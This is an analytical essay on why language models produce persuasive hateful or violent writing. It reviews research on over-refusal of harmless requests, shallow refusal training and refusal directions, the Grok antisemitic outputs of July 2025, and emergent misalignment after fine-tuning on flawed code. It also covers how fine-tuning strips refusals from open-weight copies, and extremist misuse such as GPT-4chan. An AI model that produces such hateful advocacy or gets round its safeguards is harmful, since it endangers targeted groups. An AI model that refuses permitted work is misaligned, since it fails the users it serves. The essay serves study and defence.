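Arguing for a position on request is different from holding it. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to vote on bills, court cases and survey questions. They stress that the positions a model expresses depend heavily on its role and instructions, so they do not treat the answers as evidence of beliefs. They also had voters discuss policy with a model. A model told to argue one side shifted voters' attitudes by over 10 percentage points more than a model without that instruction, which had no detectable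 persuasive effect.

Those were ordinary policy questions, but the small Qwen model fits the same pattern, since it never argued for harmful acts unless told to persuade. A hateful essay is therefore poor evidence that the model is hateful, and better evidence that it treated the request as an assignment.

### Why task framing works

People often write for positions they don't hold. A debater may have to defend a side chosen at random, a novelist may write a speech for a fanatic, and a student may summarise a book she finds repellent. A request for an essay, speech, story or summary is therefore weak evidence of what the user wants to happen in the world. Such work is nearly always legitimate, so task framing can make a request for hateful content seem legitimate too, whether or not the user intends this.

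The topic is often enough to justify refusing practical help, because working instructions for an attack are dangerous in any genre. It is a much worse guide when the request is for an argument. A scholarly analysis of genocidal propaganda, a villain's speech in a novel and a real pamphlet can share a subject and much of their vocabulary, but they are likely to affect readers differently. The analysis gives readers reasons to reject the propaganda and the novel places the speech in a story, while the pamphlet gives only reasons to approve of violence. To tell these apart, a model has to assess the likely effect of the text it is about to write, including how it would read if someone copied it out of the conversation.

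Current models are not very good at assessing outcomes. For *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) wrote 600 requests in groups of four, pairing alarming or neutral wording with a harmful or harmless outcome. None of the 12 open-weight models they tested handled both harmful requests in neutral wording and harmless requests in alarming wording well. Gemma 3 12B answered 69 per cent of these harmful requests and refused 18 per cent of these harmless ones, while Llama 3 8B answered 18 per cent and refused 65 per cent.

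Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on surface wording. The pattern in their results supports this, although part of it could reflect how cautious each developer wanted its model to be. They tested the models with questions from several academic fields, not assignments to persuade. The effect of a persuasive essay is probably harder to predict, because the harm depends on what readers come to believe.

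Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested more directly whether models respond to the task or to the content. They combined 1,357 harmful passages with nine everyday writing tasks and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51 per cent of the passages when translating and 40 per cent when summarising, but only 7 per cent when writing something new on the passage's topic.

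The low figure for new writing is evidence against a simple version of the task-framing explanation. Calling a request a writing task was not enough to make most models produce harmful text. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which produced harmful output for 41 per cent of the passages in a second task that also relied mainly on the model's own knowledge.

Hateful content also led to harmful output less often than any of the other nine kinds of content. The average hateful passage produced harmful output in 0.9 of the nine tasks, compared with 4.8 for graphic violence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than average on hateful passages, at 1.4 and 1.9 tasks, and worse still when the passages also contained threats, at 2.3 and 2.7. Developers seem to have trained models to avoid hateful content in particular, with partial success.

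These figures are hard to apply to calm advocacy for two reasons. The study used an automatic moderation tool to identify harmful outputs, and such tools can miss hatred expressed politely, so the rate for new writing could be too low. The researchers also assume that a model should stop when it meets harmful material, which is debatable for translation and summary because courts, content moderators and historians need accurate versions of hateful texts.

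### Gaps in the safety examples

Developers teach refusal mainly by training a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. If most of those requests are for instructions, the model may learn to refuse those without learning to refuse requests for essays that argue for violence.

Public datasets give some support to this idea. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examines the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. It finds that phrases such as "tutorial" and "step-by-step instructions" are unusually common, as is openly incriminating language that real wrongdoers would seldom use. Researchers use these collections largely to test models. A developer who improved a model until it passed such tests would have good evidence that it refuses blatant requests for instructions, but much less evidence that it refuses to write essays arguing for violence.

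The way developers produce refusals for training can create a second gap. Many have a model write the refusals and a classifier check them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) points out that a request drops out of the training set if the model fails to produce an acceptable refusal. This tends to remove the requests on which the model most needs training. If a model readily writes persuasive text about violence, requests for such text could be lost this way. The paper tests several fixes, including retrying with stronger steering towards refusal and pairing a failed request with a general refusal written for another request.

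According to the same paper, good examples of harmless requests on sensitive topics can be scarcer or less reliable than examples of refusals, and without them a model may learn to refuse the whole topic. A developer who added only examples of refusing to write hateful essays could end up with a model that won't help a teacher explain Nazi propaganda.

But safety data does include hateful writing. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted requests from ten earlier safety datasets into 44 categories and found that the promotion of social stereotypes was over-represented, along with hacking, fraud and sexual content. Any gap in the data must therefore be narrower than hate speech as a whole. A request for an offensive generalisation about a group differs from a request for a reasoned case that violence is necessary, so many examples of the first might not teach a model to refuse the second.

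This explanation is still the strongest of the four, because it predicts that a model will refuse one kind of request and accept the other. It also accounts for the large differences between developers, because each developer chooses its own examples. New examples could also explain the near-zero attempt rates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the companies changed many other things between versions.

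### When helpfulness and harm avoidance conflict

Post-training gives a model a tendency to complete the user's task and a tendency to avoid causing harm. The two usually agree, but they conflict when the task is to write something hateful. What the model does could then depend on how forcefully the request states the task and how obvious the harm is.

Simple changes in instructions can shift this balance. In a further experiment with 94 hateful passages, Chu and colleagues told models to check the material for safety before doing the task, which substantially reduced harmful output. The models could evidently identify much of the problem but often did not act on it unless asked.

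Wu and colleagues found that such a change can also make a model comply with fewer harmless requests. Under normal conditions, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 35 per cent of plainly harmful requests and 66 per cent of harmless requests that contained sensitive words. When they directed it to focus on safety, those figures fell to 8 and 46 per cent. When they directed it to focus on consequences, they were 6 and 50 per cent. The focus on consequences did slightly better on both measures, but the model still complied with fewer harmless requests than it did under normal conditions.

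This explanation can fit almost any result, since one can always say after the fact that helpfulness outweighed harm avoidance or the reverse. Planning an attack is also a task, yet GPT-4o refused every such request in APE. To account for the difference, the explanation must also assume that the model gives less weight to the harm in a persuasive text than to the harm in a plan. Uneven safety examples would be one reason for that, so the two explanations may describe the same problem at different points in training.

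### Registering harm without refusing

A different line of research looks inside the model. As a language model processes a request, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can compare the average activations for harmful and harmless requests:

harmfulness direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Researchers usually rescale the resulting direction to a standard length. Activations that lie further along it resemble those for harmful requests. To test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, researchers add it to the activations, which is called steering.

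Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. At the last token of the user's request, the activations reflect whether the request is harmful. After the formatting that separates the request from the reply, they reflect whether the model will refuse. At this later point, the activations for a harmful request that the model accepts resemble those for a harmless request that it accepts.

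To show that the two directions have different effects, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", showing that it had changed the model's assessment of the request. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No" and mainly made the model more likely to produce words of refusal.

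A reader of the forum post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may capture only the production of refusal words, not a general concept of declining. In the post, they also write that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. A model could therefore have a clear internal signal for one kind of harm and a faint one for another.

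Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the work to the reply itself. They studied requests designed to get past a model's safeguards, chiefly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found the same basic structure in five model families. Even when a request had not registered as harmful, a signal of harm often appeared once the model began to write the harmful reply, but usually too late to change the reply's course. Fine-tuning the models to link the two signals cut the average success rate of such requests by a factor of almost five without increasing over-refusal.

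That result suggests that the separation matters in practice, but it isn't a pure test because the fine-tuning also included ordinary examples of refusals. Chua and colleagues also found the harmfulness direction using requests from AdvBench, one of the collections that *Intent Laundering* criticises for its blatant wording, so the direction may respond partly to alarming words. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, a study of an open model, similarly warns that such directions can pick up superficial features of the text instead of its meaning.

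When a model writes a calm essay in favour of violence, its harm signal may have activated without leading to a refusal, or the polite request may not have activated the signal at all. Developers would need to strengthen the link between harm and refusal in the first case, and provide better examples of harmful persuasion in the second. Researchers could distinguish the two by measuring the harm and refusal signals on pairs of requests about the same act, one for practical help and one for an argument. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

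### Refusals that depend on the first words

Refusals tend to start the same way. In a test with 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 per cent of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of these opening words in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They used the version of Llama 2 7B without post-training, which gave harmful replies to 69 per cent of the requests. When they started its replies with a short apology and refusal, the harmful share fell to 2 per cent. For Gemma 7B, it fell from 85 to 1 per cent.

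Models without safety training could behave almost like trained ones if their reply began with a refusal. Qi and colleagues then compared the next-word probabilities of the trained and untrained versions at each point in a harmful reply. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The researchers called this "shallow safety alignment", meaning that the training had mainly taught the models to start with a refusal.

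Part of the reason, *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) notes, is that people usually refuse at the start of a reply, so the refusals in training examples come at the start too. Developers also limit how far training can move a model from its earlier behaviour, and changing only the opening of a response is an efficient way to stay within that limit.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace the pattern to the mathematics of training in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. For each token in an example, the adjustment to the model's score for the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The adjustment is therefore nine times as large at a probability of 0.1 as at 0.9. A model that has written "I cannot" can already predict the rest of a refusal fairly well, so it learns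 little from the later words. Lyu and colleagues prove that learning concentrates on the opening if the later words are almost certain. In the Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but stayed well short of certainty, so learning from the later words would shrink but not stop.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a related explanation, that models fail to finish learning at later positions in a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow refusal as typical of current models. It proposes that a model first write an assessment of the request and a decision, which then controls the reply.

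This weakness matters more in an essay, because the violent conclusion may come many paragraphs after the opening. The first lines may describe a social problem in the same terms as thousands of harmless essays. A model that rarely refuses after the first words will probably continue to the end.

This helps to explain why a model doesn't stop halfway, but not why it starts. Models with equally shallow training still refuse to start writing a plan for an attack. The clearest measurements also come from small models released in 2023 and 2024. Many newer models reason before they reply, which gives them a chance to identify the problem first, and Gemini 3 Pro argued for harmful acts far less often when set to reason for longer. But more reasoning can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B answered 18 per cent of harmful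 requests, compared with 20 per cent for the standard version, but refused 57 per cent of harmless ones, compared with 38 per cent.

### Why the prose comes out polished

Someone can ask for hateful text in one crude, misspelt sentence and receive a well-organised essay, because post-training has shaped how the model writes about whatever topic it is given.

Reward models encourage this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on pairs of replies made to differ mainly in one feature, such as length, technical vocabulary or lists. The models scored the reply with a list higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the longer reply higher in 60.1 per cent. In the models' training data, people had chosen the reply with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one reply had one. The two figures for lists come from different sets of replies, but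 they suggest that training can turn a moderate human preference into a strong one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports the same kind of amplification for length, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that recent reward models still favour phrasing typical of certain language models.

Studies of style come closer to explaining a well-built essay with a measured tone than a preference for lists or length does. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found about half as many pronouns in essays written with language models as in people's own essays, a sign of a less personal style. Even when asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent. Human editors typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

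Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, also found that ChatGPT changed its style less than people do when moving between genres, and relied more on nouns. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared older models that weren't post-trained to follow instructions with newer ones that were, and found a narrower vocabulary and range of sentence structures in the newer group. Because the groups differed in both age and training, the comparison can't show which mattered. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) cites better evidence from an earlier study, which found that the version of Llama without such training writes much more like a human than the version with it.

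This would explain why GPT-3 could imitate the foul language of a neo-Nazi forum in 2020, while a current assistant tends by default to write something closer to a policy paper, though users can ask for other styles. Safety training may also contribute to the polish. If raters penalise slurs more reliably than hateful arguments, a model would learn to drop the slurs and keep the arguments. None of these studies tested this on hateful text.

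## What happens when a model's instructions or training are changed

People other than the user can also change what a model writes. A developer or operator can edit the system prompt, which takes effect in the next conversation without changing the model's parameters, or weights. Someone with access to training can fine-tune the model, which changes the weights and can have unintended effects. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do both without the original developer finding out.

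### Grok in July 2025

The system prompt comes first in every conversation, so one new sentence there can affect every reply. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that such an edit can change a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. Musk had accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised an overhaul. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, xAI added two instructions to Grok's public system prompt over the 4 July weekend in 2025. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and it was not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune notes that the second instruction applied only to well-supported claims.

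A further change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI later explained in a thread, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that an update to the code around the model had brought back some outdated instructions on handling users' posts. These instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Grok made antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and gave itself a nickname based on his name.

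The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. The company apologised, removed the outdated code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt.

xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying model. The timing supports this, but an instruction to match the tone of a conversation can't teach a model antisemitism. The model must already have been able to write such text, and the instructions made it more likely to do so. Musk came close to saying this on 12 July. In a post that the technology site Maginative reproduces, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model.

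It is also unclear how much the weekend's instructions contributed, since nobody outside xAI can rerun the system as it was then. They did have some effect on Grok's politics. The New York Times put the same questions to different versions of Grok, and The Decoder reports that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The shift was largest on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination.

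When users asked the next version, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about the nickname from the week before. xAI changed the prompt again on 15 July, partly to stop Grok from basing its answers on what earlier versions had said (Willison, 2025). Grok still came last in ADL's AI Index later that year.

Grok's replies, unlike benchmark outputs, went straight to the public, and they were crude enough for people to recognise as hateful at once. If a prompt change had instead made the bot add politely worded fear speech to its answers, xAI might have taken much longer to notice.

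### Emergent misalignment

People sometimes deliberately fine-tune a model on hateful text, as the maker of GPT-4chan did with posts from 4chan, and the model predictably becomes hateful. In emergent misalignment, a model becomes hostile after training on examples that contain no hostility. Researchers call a model misaligned when it behaves in harmful ways that its developers did not intend.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm.

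The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. Some answers recommended violence or crime, and some praised Nazi ideology. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate rose to about 50 per cent.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. Giving flawed code to someone who asked for working code looks malicious, unlike giving it to a teacher who needs an example.

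Other teams have repeated the experiment with mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice produced a strong effect in Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that flawed code had not affected.

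| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Flawed code | About 50% | Betley and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Flawed code | 20% | Betley and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Flawed code | 7.5% | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Flawed code | No consistent effect | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Risky financial advice | 40.7% | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* |

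The two rates for GPT-4o come from the same eight questions, so they show how much a result can vary between teams. The choice of questions also affects the rate. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original team had picked those eight because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions that the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

The training data seems to matter even more. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the flawed code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models in that test became misaligned. Bad medical advice is closer in meaning to questions about harming people than bad code is. By the same logic, the effects of training on data slightly hostile to some group might spread more easily than the effects of either, although these experiments did not test that.

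Refusal tests can miss hostility that appears in a model's answers to ordinary questions. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, GPT-4o refused 99.0 per cent of openly harmful requests before it was trained on flawed code and 98.1 per cent afterwards. By contrast, models that Betley and colleagues trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not become hostile in answer to ordinary questions. Developers who change a model therefore need to check its responses to both kinds of prompt.

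### Hostility towards groups

Researchers at AE Studio, an AI company, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and described the results in a Wall Street Journal article, which Bownds (2025) reposted. They asked the model more than 10,000 neutral questions about the futures it preferred for various groups of people. The original model always answered positively. After the model was fine-tuned on a few examples of flawed code, its answers included a wish for the eradication of Jews. According to Futurism's *This Machine Hates*, the researchers needed only $10 for access to OpenAI's developer platform.

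Examples chosen for a newspaper can't show how common such answers were. Better figures come from a benchmark by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, which made 104 altered models, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. For each behaviour they calculated a shift:

shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

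A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now behaves badly every time. If a model gave discriminatory answers 20 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift would be 0.5. These are the averages over the 13 datasets:

| Model | Discrimination | Abusive content | All eight behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
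| Qwen3 8B | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Models that the team trained on good answers to the same requests hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the shifts. The two newest models changed least, but this may not mean that they are safer. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 because of how that model is built. Ministral also lost some general ability, so part of its high score may reflect poor answers rather than hostile ones.

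The most useful result for this subject comes from training models on flawed code. Averaged over the eight models, answers to the original eight questions showed no misalignment after this training, but discrimination had shifted by 0.18. A developer who relied on those questions would have missed that the models had become more prejudiced.

The benchmark is limited because the team trained each combination only once and used language models as judges. It also scored discrimination by comparing answers with reference answers, which is weak evidence of whether a model would write a long argument for violence.

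### Why narrow training spreads

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for an explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. Then they did the following:

1. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or flawed code, and picked out the 1,000 most promising of 2.1 million.
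2. They strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it became misaligned.
3. They weakened the most effective ones in the fine-tuned models to see whether the misalignment went away.
4. They looked up which texts activated those features most strongly.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the feature with the greatest effect the "toxic persona". It responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal, a villain from a story and a misogynist.

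Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning it only on bad advice can strengthen its imitation of someone who would give such advice, because this makes all the training examples more probable at once. Such a person would also have ugly opinions on other subjects, so the model starts to express those too.

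This account fits GPT-3's ability to write in the voices of a neo-Nazi forum before it was post-trained as an assistant. It also fits the finding that models without safety training become misaligned in the same way, which means safety training can't be the only cause. But different datasets activated different features and produced different kinds of misbehaviour, so a single villainous character is too simple an explanation.

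When the researchers strengthened the toxic persona feature, GPT-4o wrote like a comically evil character. Most readers would dismiss such text, so emergent misalignment is a poor way to produce persuasive hateful essays. It is still a serious problem for a company whose customers see the answers.

The effect can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to about 0.1 per cent by fine-tuning the affected model on roughly 120 examples of secure code. Stopping the training early also helped in five of the seven cases that Schreiber and Goldstein studied with flawed code, where the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared. With medical advice, however, stopping early never prevented misalignment without a larger loss of skill.

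Some fixes for misalignment may only hide it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three common fixes all reduced misaligned answers, but some of the bad behaviour returned when a request contained certain triggers, including harmless ones. A model could therefore pass a standard test after such a fix and still fail in ordinary use.

### Fine-tuning a model to persuade

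A company might fine-tune a model to be more persuasive for an ordinary reason, such as selling shoes or encouraging exercise. *Emergent Persuasion*, a December 2025 study, tested whether a model trained this way would also argue for harmful claims without being told to.

The researchers started with a published collection of 1,294 arguments on 56 uncontroversial topics and removed the 280 that relied on deception. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest. Then they ran the version of APE that leaves out the instruction to persuade. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on answers written in the voice of an evil character.

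| Type of claim | Before fine-tuning | After benign persuasion | After "evil" examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weaker human control over AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

Benign training more than doubled the attempt rate on conspiracy theories. It also raised the rate on harmless opinions from 59 to 72 per cent, but the rate on divisive issues hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that the model learned a habit of arguing for one side. The original model usually gave both sides, while the fine-tuned version tended to pick one and defend it, even on whether fresh juice tastes better than bottled.

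The result for harmful acts is much weaker. APE has 100 topics of this kind, so 4 per cent means four topics, which is too few to rule out chance after a single training run. The large figure for the "evil" examples is less surprising, because those examples were harmful.

The researchers also steered the original model towards an evil, sycophantic or dishonest character without fine-tuning it. Its tone changed as expected, but it did not reliably argue more, and it never argued for harmful acts. Sounding malicious and trying to persuade seem to be at least partly separate.

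A result from one small model shows that an effect is possible and worth looking for elsewhere, but not how often it occurs in the large models behind popular chat assistants, which have had different and usually more extensive safety training. It is also unclear whether those models would show the effect more or less often, since Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment mainly in very large models, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. The study also used only one dataset and relied on language models as judges, and nobody measured whether the arguments would convince people.

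Small models still matter because they are cheap to fine-tune and many organisations use them. A developer who trains one to sell products would be wise to test it on conspiracy theories before releasing it.

### Why corrections do not reach a downloaded copy

Requests to a hosted model go to the provider's servers, so the provider can look for abuse, suspend accounts, add filters, edit the system prompt or replace the model. xAI was able to stop Grok within a day because every reply passed through xAI's systems. Google could likewise replace the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with one that argued for harmful acts far less often.

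Providers keep much of this control when they let customers fine-tune a hosted model, because they can inspect the training data and withdraw the resulting model. But *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* warns that inspection can miss problems, because the data need not contain the harmful behaviour it produces. For example, a hate speech filter would not flag the 6,000 samples of flawed code used in that study.

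Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without contacting the developer, who can't see the requests or replies and has no account to suspend. If the developer later finds that the model writes advocacy of mass harm and publishes a safer version, nobody has to install it, and people who want such text have a good reason to keep the old one. Removing the files from a website stops new downloads there, but people who already have copies can keep and share them.

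Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can write its system prompt and decide whether to run any filters. Deliberate fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals. Earlier studies cited by Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even small amounts of harmless data can weaken refusals by accident. Scores for open-weight models, such as ADL's, therefore describe the models as their developers released them, and an altered copy may behave very differently.

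Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor requests and install a newer version much as xAI or Google can. Open weights also let outsiders study these problems. Domingues and colleagues could fine-tune eight models 13 times each and examine the results only because the developers had published the parameters.

A developer can't influence every copy of a model after releasing it, so it needs to test before release how fine-tuning by other people could change the model's behavior.

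## What extremists have done with generated text so far

Most documented extremist uses of generative AI involve images, video and audio. Fewer known cases involve text, and the best documented of these is a researcher's prank. The text cases are mainly forum abuse, chatbot conversations and translation, not argued essays. Investigators may be missing some generated text, because an essay pasted into a forum may lack the labels or visible flaws that often identify a generated picture.

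### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned it on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynistic views. He then had bots pose as people and post the model's output on the same board.

The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours, according to The Gradient (2022). The board usually gets about 150,000 posts a day, according to The Next Web, so those 15,000 posts equaled about a tenth of its normal daily traffic.

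Kilcher's own description, *gpt4chan_model_float16* (2022), and both news accounts say that Kilcher started from GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters. Baele's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter finished no earlier than May 2025, says the model was GPT-3. The difference matters because Kilcher did not need anyone's permission to alter GPT-J.

Accounts also differ on how well the bots passed as people. Baele writes that users took a long time to understand what was happening, and he takes this as evidence that the posts were highly credible. The Gradient reports that users were confused at first but soon concluded that a bot was responsible because it posted so often. Kilcher said people had wondered why someone from the Seychelles was posting in every thread and making rather incoherent statements about themselves.

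Kilcher published the model and the code for running it, but not the code for the posting bots. People downloaded the model over 1,400 times before the hosting site, Hugging Face, disabled access. By then, others had put copies elsewhere. Kilcher called the project a prank and argued that nobody had shown a concrete case of harm. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning what he had done.

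Nobody appears to have measured whether GPT-4chan's posts changed any reader's views, so the lack of documented harm is weak evidence that there was none. The posts also imitated those on a board known for abuse, where most readers were used to such language. The model is good evidence that one skilled person could automate hateful posting in 2022, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a reasoned case for violence.

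### Altered models on 4chan

The next year, 4chan users began making their own altered models. Meta announced its LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and limited access to approved people, but a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan. *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023) describes how users shared tutorials and, within about two weeks of the leak, had versions that produced antisemitic conspiracy claims. Users also made chatbots that played insulting caricatures of a Black woman and a young left-wing activist, partly with the public service Character.AI. Meta asked for the link's removal, but altered copies kept circulating.

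Siegel relies largely on screenshots that users chose to post. They show what the altered models could write, but not how many people used them. He warns that such chatbots will entrench users' hatred, but he did not measure any change in their beliefs.

People can also easily confuse an unrestricted model with an extremist one. Baele writes that extremist models have started to appear, citing Siegel's article and naming a variant of LLaMA. Siegel describes that variant as "entirely uncensored" and says it could give advice on joining the Islamic State group. Such a model may write propaganda for anyone who asks, but people can want one for many other reasons.

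Translation may be the use of generated text with the clearest practical benefit to an established movement. Baele reports that supporters of Islamic State have used AI transcription and translation to spread statements first made in Arabic. A human propagandist has already supplied the argument, so the model does not need to invent one.

### Antisemitic posts on social media

For *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, collected 307 AI-generated posts from five large platforms between January 2025 and February 2026. Of these posts, 98.4 per cent dated from June 2025 or later. Together, the 307 posts had more than 30 million views.

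Video-based platforms accounted for 79 per cent of the posts. The examples in the report are cartoons, fake film trailers, fake news broadcasts and songs. The closest to an argued case for violence is an Arabic-language video on X that echoes the manifesto of the man accused of a deadly shooting outside a Jewish museum in Washington. The video's first-person monologue presents violence against Jews as an ethical response to Israel's actions. CyberWell classes the video as AI-generated, but a person could have written the monologue.

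CyberWell's method would also miss much generated text. Its analysts identified AI content from platform labels, watermarks, visual signs and users' statements. Someone who copies an essay from a chatbot and posts it under their own name leaves none of these clues. The near absence of essays from the collection is therefore weak evidence that they are rare on social media.

A third of the posts called for violence against Jews or justified it. CyberWell found such content more than twice as common in this collection as in its 2025 collection of posts made by users. AI tools may not explain the difference, because the collections also differ in other ways. A single song celebrating attacks on Israel accounts for a significant share of the new collection, and 8 per cent of the new collection came from X, compared with 37 per cent of the older one.

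One Instagram account made 5.5 per cent of the posts in the collection but received 18.6 per cent of the views. Its 17 posts averaged about 330,000 views each, compared with roughly 85,000 for the other posts. Everyone in the collection had access to the tools, so an established following or a talent for attracting attention probably explains much of the difference.

### Alarm and reassurance

Baele sets out two opposing positions on what generative AI will do for extremists, and deliberately exaggerates both to make the contrast clear.

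People alarmed by the technology argue that it helps extremists more than those trying to stop them. They say a small group can use it to produce large amounts of material in many languages, fill a forum with fake supporters, hold long personal conversations with possible recruits, and blackmail and harass people. They add that people with technical skills can get around safeguards, legislation is slow, and rules on data and procurement hold back democracies' security services.

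Societies may adapt to extremists' use of AI. Governments have acted faster than they usually do, technology companies don't want their products associated with terrorism, and AI also helps moderators and police find extremist material. Extremists may not want to use AI much either. Followers who revere a cleric's theology or a jihadist leader's poetry may think less of him if they learn that a program wrote it, and Islamists debate which AI tools their religion permits.

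Baele and Brace (2024) likewise argue in *AI Extremism* that some kinds of extremist are more likely than others to take up each use of AI. This matters for persuasive essays because the groups that care most about serious argument have the most to lose if they are caught using a model. CREST suggested in 2022 that such a group might keep human writing on its official website and fill an unofficial Telegram channel with generated text. It might also turn to models when short of staff or money. As generated writing improves, the risk of being caught falls, so these groups may become less reluctant to use it.

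Baele finds both positions too simple because both treat AI as a revolution. He instead expects a ratchet in which extremists adopt the technology, states respond with new laws, surveillance and AI systems of their own, and extremists adapt again. In his view, both sides become more capable, and citizens end up with a more intrusive state. He argues by analogy with the history of war, smuggling and counter-terrorism, so counting current cases can't show whether he is right.

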